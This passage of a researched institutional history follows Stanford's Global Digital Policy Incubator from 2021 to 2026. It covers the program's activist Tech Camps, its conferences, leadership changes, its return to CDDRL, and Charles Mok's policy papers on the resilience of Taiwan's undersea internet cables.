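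The second camp took place entirely online, as the organizers later confirmed. ICNL advertised 25 places and 16 hours of teaching, in two-hour sessions on Tuesdays and Thursdays from July 13 to August 5, 2021. The planned subjects were AI's effects on civic space, disinformation, biometric surveillance, and the spread of "digital authoritarianism", the use of technology by governments to control their citizens.

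ICNL next invited applications for a camp at Stanford on September 14 to 16, 2022, with 20 to 30 participants and spyware among the subjects. This camp was probably postponed to March 7 to 10, 2023, when the organizers held one at Stanford. Stanford called the next camp, planned for 2024, the fourth, and the camps of 2020, 2021 and March 2023 already account for the first three. No announcement of a postponement has been found.

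The executive director of Rudi International, a digital rights group in the Democratic Republic of Congo, attended the March 2023 camp and wrote an account of it for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which had helped to pay for the trip. About 30 people were expected, and those who came included activists from Kyrgyzstan, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Argentina and Peru. They compared how their governments used laws and commercial technology to watch and silence critics. They also discussed whether the EU's planned AI Act might become a model for other countries, as its data protection law had.

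The director found the lessons on how the internet works especially useful. The director wrote that campaigners against internet shutdowns are more convincing when they understand how a government carries one out, and that they need some technical knowledge to influence the bodies that set internet standards. The account is specific about what the camp taught, but it came from a grateful guest and describes no resulting change in policy.

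By September 2023 the camps had trained 86 people from 51 countries, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). The known figures for the three camps total about 80, so at least one of the later camps must have been slightly larger than planned. Ten of the 13 grants followed the first camp and at most three followed the other two, a drop that matters because the grants produced the most visible results.

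The organizers knew that follow-up was difficult. In a 2023 proposal for a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, they asked how participants could contribute to wider campaigns in the months and years after such a short camp. They wanted former participants to explain at the session how the camp had led them into research and advocacy.

### Conferences and the Summit for Democracy

GDPi also held conferences on how authoritarian governments use digital technology. Its home page lists "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism Conference: China, AI and Human Rights" and "Digital Activism and Authoritarian Adaptation in the Middle East", with videos of both but no dates or partners. The Middle East conference took place by mid-2021, since the Cyber Policy Center's two-year review mentions it. The date of the China conference is less certain. It is unclear whether either conference led to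 a report or policy proposals. Two conferences are also not enough to show that GDPi kept its 2017 promise to hold a global conference every year.

The same page lists the 2021 Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments that President Biden hosted that December, beside a heading for "Featured Policy Proposals". This suggests that GDPi offered proposals in connection with the summit, but the listing doesn't show what they contained, who helped to write them or whether any government adopted them. GDPi also lists a 2021 conference called "Struggle for Democracy", the digital rights conference RightsCon in 2022, and an assembly of the World Movement for Democracy, a network of activists. The list is evidence that GDPi was involved in these events, but its role is unclear, and the list doesn't show whether its involvement had lasting results.

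## After Donahoe left for government, 2023 to 2026

On September 5, 2023, Donahoe became the first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom at the US State Department. The president had recently created the post in the department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy to oversee US efforts to protect online freedom worldwide. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador who led the bureau, called her the department's "chief advocate" for online freedoms, digital inclusion and information integrity. Secretary of State Antony Blinken named the same three priorities, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. These subjects were close to GDPi's own, but Donahoe now represented one of the governments that GDPi had tried to bring together with companies and activists.

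The Freeman Spogli Institute announced that Donahoe was taking a leave of absence from Stanford and that GDPi would "continue its regular operations" in the meantime. Charles Mok would stay on as a visiting scholar, and GDPi and ICNL would hold a fourth Tech Camp at Stanford in the fall quarter of 2024. The institute did not name an acting executive director, so Diamond, as principal investigator, was presumably in charge.

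### How far regular operations continued

There is no good evidence that the 2024 Tech Camp took place. The organizers' proposal for a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2023 WS 461 Mobilization and Coalition Building* (2023), also listed a fourth camp in 2024 as an expected outcome. But the latest camp described by a participant is the one in March 2023, in an account published by APC. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's own page on the camps covers only the first, in 2020. The absence of a 2024 camp from that page is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the page also leaves out the camps that took place in 2021 and 2023. The fourth camp may have gone ahead without publicity, but it seems more likely to have been canceled or postponed, because earlier camps left behind applications, grants or participants' accounts.

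Mok's article on competition between governments to regulate AI came out on November 7, 2023, two months after Donahoe left, according to the copy on Mok's blog (*Why Trump's Conflict of Interest Over a TikTok Sale Matters*). GDPi's running list of its work, *What's New*, has 12 newer entries above that article. Of these 13 entries, 11 are by Mok or feature him. The other two are a special issue of the online magazine *Taiwan Insight*, to which he contributed, and a podcast on digital identity systems in China and Venezuela. None of the 13 is labeled "event".

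The list is incomplete here too, omitting the 2023 camp and even the program's main research paper of 2024, so it is not proof that GDPi held no events. Mok's writing had dominated the list since early 2022, well before Donahoe left. Stanford's statement was therefore accurate about the writing, which continued much as before. It is harder to defend for the meetings and training that had distinguished GDPi from other technology policy programs. The last well-documented GDPi gathering is the March 2023 camp.

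### Charles Mok

Mok is an engineer and internet entrepreneur who went into politics. In 1994 he co-founded HKNet, one of Hong Kong's first internet service providers, which the Japanese company NTT Communications bought in 2000. People in the information technology industry elected him to represent their constituency in Hong Kong's Legislative Council, where he served from 2012 to 2020. According to CDDRL's profile *Charles Mok*, he founded Tech for Good Asia in 2021 to promote socially useful technology. He has two engineering degrees from Purdue University and is a trustee of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet.

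He became a research scholar between November 2023, when GDPi still listed him as a visiting scholar, and October 2024, when an article called him a research scholar. CDDRL's profile lists him as "Research Affiliate" at the top but "Research Scholar" in the text below.

Much of his work concerns China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. He has written about censorship, data trade, TikTok and the semiconductor industry, mostly in short articles for outside publications. His longest-running subject at GDPi is the physical network that connects Taiwan to the rest of the internet.

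### Taiwan's undersea cables

Mok's main research paper for GDPi was *Strengthening Taiwan's Critical Digital Lifeline*, written with Kenny Huang and dated July 29, 2024. Huang chaired the board of the Taiwan Network Information Center, the island's domain name registry, and the executive council of the body that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific. The paper assessed how Taiwan's internet would cope with natural disasters, cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict. That October, Mok and Huang summarized it in *The Most Critical Resilience Questions of Them All* (Mok and Huang, 2024).

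Fifteen undersea cables connected Taiwan to the global network at the time, with a combined capacity of more than 100 terabits per second. Earthquakes had often damaged them. Chinese ships had allegedly cut both cables to Matsu, a Taiwanese island nine kilometers from the mainland, within a week of each other. Mok and Huang treated that incident as a warning that Taiwan itself could lose its connection to the outside world.

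Mok and Huang thought slow repairs made this danger much worse. A handful of companies dominate the cable industry and often prioritize new cables over repairs. The two wanted the government to study whether Taiwan could build its own repair capacity. The island already had strong shipping and shipbuilding industries, which could work with experienced American or Japanese firms.

They also rejected the popular idea that satellites could replace the cables. Ukraine had used Elon Musk's Starlink during the war with Russia, but mainly for critical government and military communications, while civilians could still use land connections through countries such as Poland. Taiwan has no land border, and it could not count on Starlink because Musk had said in 2022 that Chinese officials told him not to offer the service in China, and Beijing considers Taiwan part of China. Taiwan was working with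 European satellite companies and planned to launch six satellites of its own from 2026, at a cost of US$1.23 billion, but the government intended the backup equipment mainly for outlying islands and remote villages.

Mok and Huang's more original argument was that Taiwan could benefit from the tensions that threatened it. The US government had stopped licensing American operators to land cables in Hong Kong, and China was obstructing new projects in the South China Sea. Companies were therefore routing new cables through Guam and the Philippines. Mok and Huang argued that Taiwan should work with Japan and the Philippines to become a "transfer station" on the new routes, which would bring business and give the island more spare connections.

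To pay for this, they suggested public financing on a European model and investment by companies that depend on the cables, including the chipmaker TSMC. They also called for an expert group drawn from industry, civil society and academia, the kind of multi-stakeholder arrangement GDPi had promoted since its founding. But they thought neither this group nor the digital ministry could coordinate the whole effort, which needed the president or the top of the executive branch.

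The case for local repair ships is strong if the danger is an earthquake or a series of suspicious accidents. It is weaker for a blockade, the threat that Mok and Huang took most seriously. A navy surrounding Taiwan could cut new cables along with old ones and keep repair ships in port. More connections would make this harder and slower, but Taiwan would still need a link that does not cross the seabed, and the satellites it was planning would not be enough.

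Two years later, Taiwan was reforming its laws and policies to protect the cables but still depended on international arrangements for repairs, according to ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute. There is no evidence that the GDPi paper influenced the reforms. ISDP also warned that limited energy and water could make the island less attractive for cable investment, a problem for the "transfer station" idea. The number of cables had not grown. Hsu (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, counted 14 international cables and ten between Taiwan's own islands. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *When Taiwan Goes Dark*, a notice about a television interview with Mok and Huang, also gave 14, so their original 15 may have been counted differently.

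### From Taiwan to the rest of the world

In the summer of 2026, Mok extended the argument to other countries in *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* (Mok, 2026). He wrote that cables carry up to 99 percent of data between continents and that damage to them had become more common around Taiwan and in the Baltic Sea. Most of the ships found to have caused damage in those two areas had Russian or Chinese owners or registration. He saw this as "gray-zone" activity, meaning coercion that is easy to deny and stays below the level likely to provoke a military response.

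The law makes denial easier. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country can arrest and prosecute people who damage cables within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Farther out, jurisdiction belongs to the country where the ship is registered or the suspect is a citizen. Mok compared two cases:

- In February 2025 the *Hong Tai 58*, a Chinese vessel registered in Togo, cut a cable inside Taiwan's territorial sea. Taiwan arrested the captain, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison that June.
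- In November 2024 the *Yi Peng 3* damaged a Baltic cable after dragging its anchor for more than 180 nautical miles. This happened in international waters, so China led the investigation, and Chinese officials were present when the crew answered questions.

Mok recommended that democracies develop better-protected cables and warning systems, pay for more cables and landing sites, use the shift in Pacific routes to spread traffic more widely, build up regional repair fleets, and coordinate globally, including by changing the law. He said East Asian governments could copy Nordic Warden, a British-led system that uses AI to analyze ship movements and warn northern European countries of risks, if they agreed to share their data.

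The first four steps need money and cooperation among allies. Reforming the law of the sea is much harder, as Mok admitted, because China and Russia are parties to the convention and would have little reason to agree. He also criticized the US for doing too little with its allies. New American rules in August 2025 restricted Chinese companies' involvement in cables that reach the US, but did nothing to protect the many other cables the global internet depends on.

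The Global Digital Policy Incubator's home page lists two areas of focus, digital freedom and digital security. The cable papers belong to the second, as they are about keeping networks running and deterring hostile states. Human rights law, which was central to Donahoe and Metzger's argument in 2019, hardly comes up in them.

Mok has stayed closer to the program's original questions in his shorter pieces. In interviews published in June 2025 as *Reflections at the Edge of Democracy and Tech* (Jahangir, Jackson and Hendrix, 2025), he said that the momentum for regulating technology had faded within a year, as even Europeans began to worry about falling behind the US and China. He was struck by how openly American technology companies had supported Donald Trump for their own profit. But he thought AI gave smaller countries a chance to build their own models and depend less on the largest companies.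 In February 2026 he published two articles on new AI laws in Asia. According to their titles, Taiwan's law "can be a model for Asia" and South Korea "may regret being first".

### The return to CDDRL

At some point in these years, GDPi moved back to CDDRL, the center where it had started. There is no known announcement of the move, so the best evidence is the addresses that GDPi and its staff gave for the program at different times.

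| Date | Evidence | Center |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Author note in Mok and Huang's article | Cyber Policy Center |
| June 2025 | Description of Mok by Jahangir and colleagues | Cyber Policy Center |
| November 2025 | Stored copy of the Global Digital Policy Incubator's older mission page | Cyber Policy Center |
| April 2026 | Stored copy of the Global Digital Policy Incubator's newer mission page | CDDRL |
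| Summer 2026 | Author note in Mok's article | CDDRL |

These dates suggest the move happened between November 2025 and April 2026, but the November 2025 copy may have been out of date, since Stanford often leaves old pages online. Mok's profile at the Freeman Spogli Institute, his center's parent institute (*Charles Mok*), still placed GDPi at the Cyber Policy Center in June 2026, after CDDRL had claimed it. Diamond's biography on the GDPi team page also places it at the Cyber Policy Center, although the entries for Mok and Donahoe on the same page give CDDRL. A safer range is mid-2025 to April 2026, though the earlier limit relies on a description of Mok that may also have been out of date.

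In *CDDRL 2025 Year in Review and 2026 in Preview*, CDDRL's director, Kathryn Stoner, named two programs that the center had launched in 2025, the Democracy Action Lab and an Israel studies program, but did not mention GDPi. GDPi may not have returned yet, or its return may have been a small administrative change that did not seem worth reporting.

By April 2026, GDPi was also gone from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's menu of programs. Of the center's four original programs, only the Program on Democracy and the Internet was still listed. The Stanford Internet Observatory had ended in 2024, but no known source connects that with GDPi's move.

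Stanford has given no public reason for the return. One plausible explanation is that after Donahoe left, GDPi depended mainly on Diamond, who had remained on CDDRL's core faculty. The program's stated purpose did not change with either move.

### The program in 2026

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's website still hosts the GDPi team page, which lists three people. Diamond leads the program as principal investigator, Mok is a research scholar, and Donahoe is an affiliated scholar. There is no executive director or program manager. GDPi's home page features the 2024 Taiwan paper, followed by events from 2022 and earlier.

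Donahoe left the State Department on December 13, 2024, after 15 months as envoy. Her biography describes the post of executive director as one she held previously, although a leave of absence normally implies a return to the same job. It is unclear when she gave up the post or whether Stanford looked for a successor. She is vice chair of the board of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American organization that supports democratic groups abroad, and she is managing partner of Sympatico Ventures, according to Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy.

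Her biography at CDDRL also sets out GDPi's current research priorities:

- how approaches to governing AI are changing around the world
- technical ways of aligning AI with democratic norms
- how authoritarian governments' digital policies and practices are developing
- new tools for supporting democracy that use blockchain or AI

Mok's articles cover the first and third of these. The second is new for GDPi. Aligning an AI system generally means getting it to behave as people intend, and doing this with technical methods differs from applying human rights law to the companies that build it. The technical work would require machine learning expertise, which none of the three biographies mentions, though GDPi could find it elsewhere at Stanford. The program has not explained which democratic norms it means or how researchers would test whether a system follows them.

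Donahoe has no known publications on AI governance or alignment since the start of 2025. GDPi's list of its work includes nothing by her from that period, but the list has many gaps, and she may have written or spoken on these subjects elsewhere.
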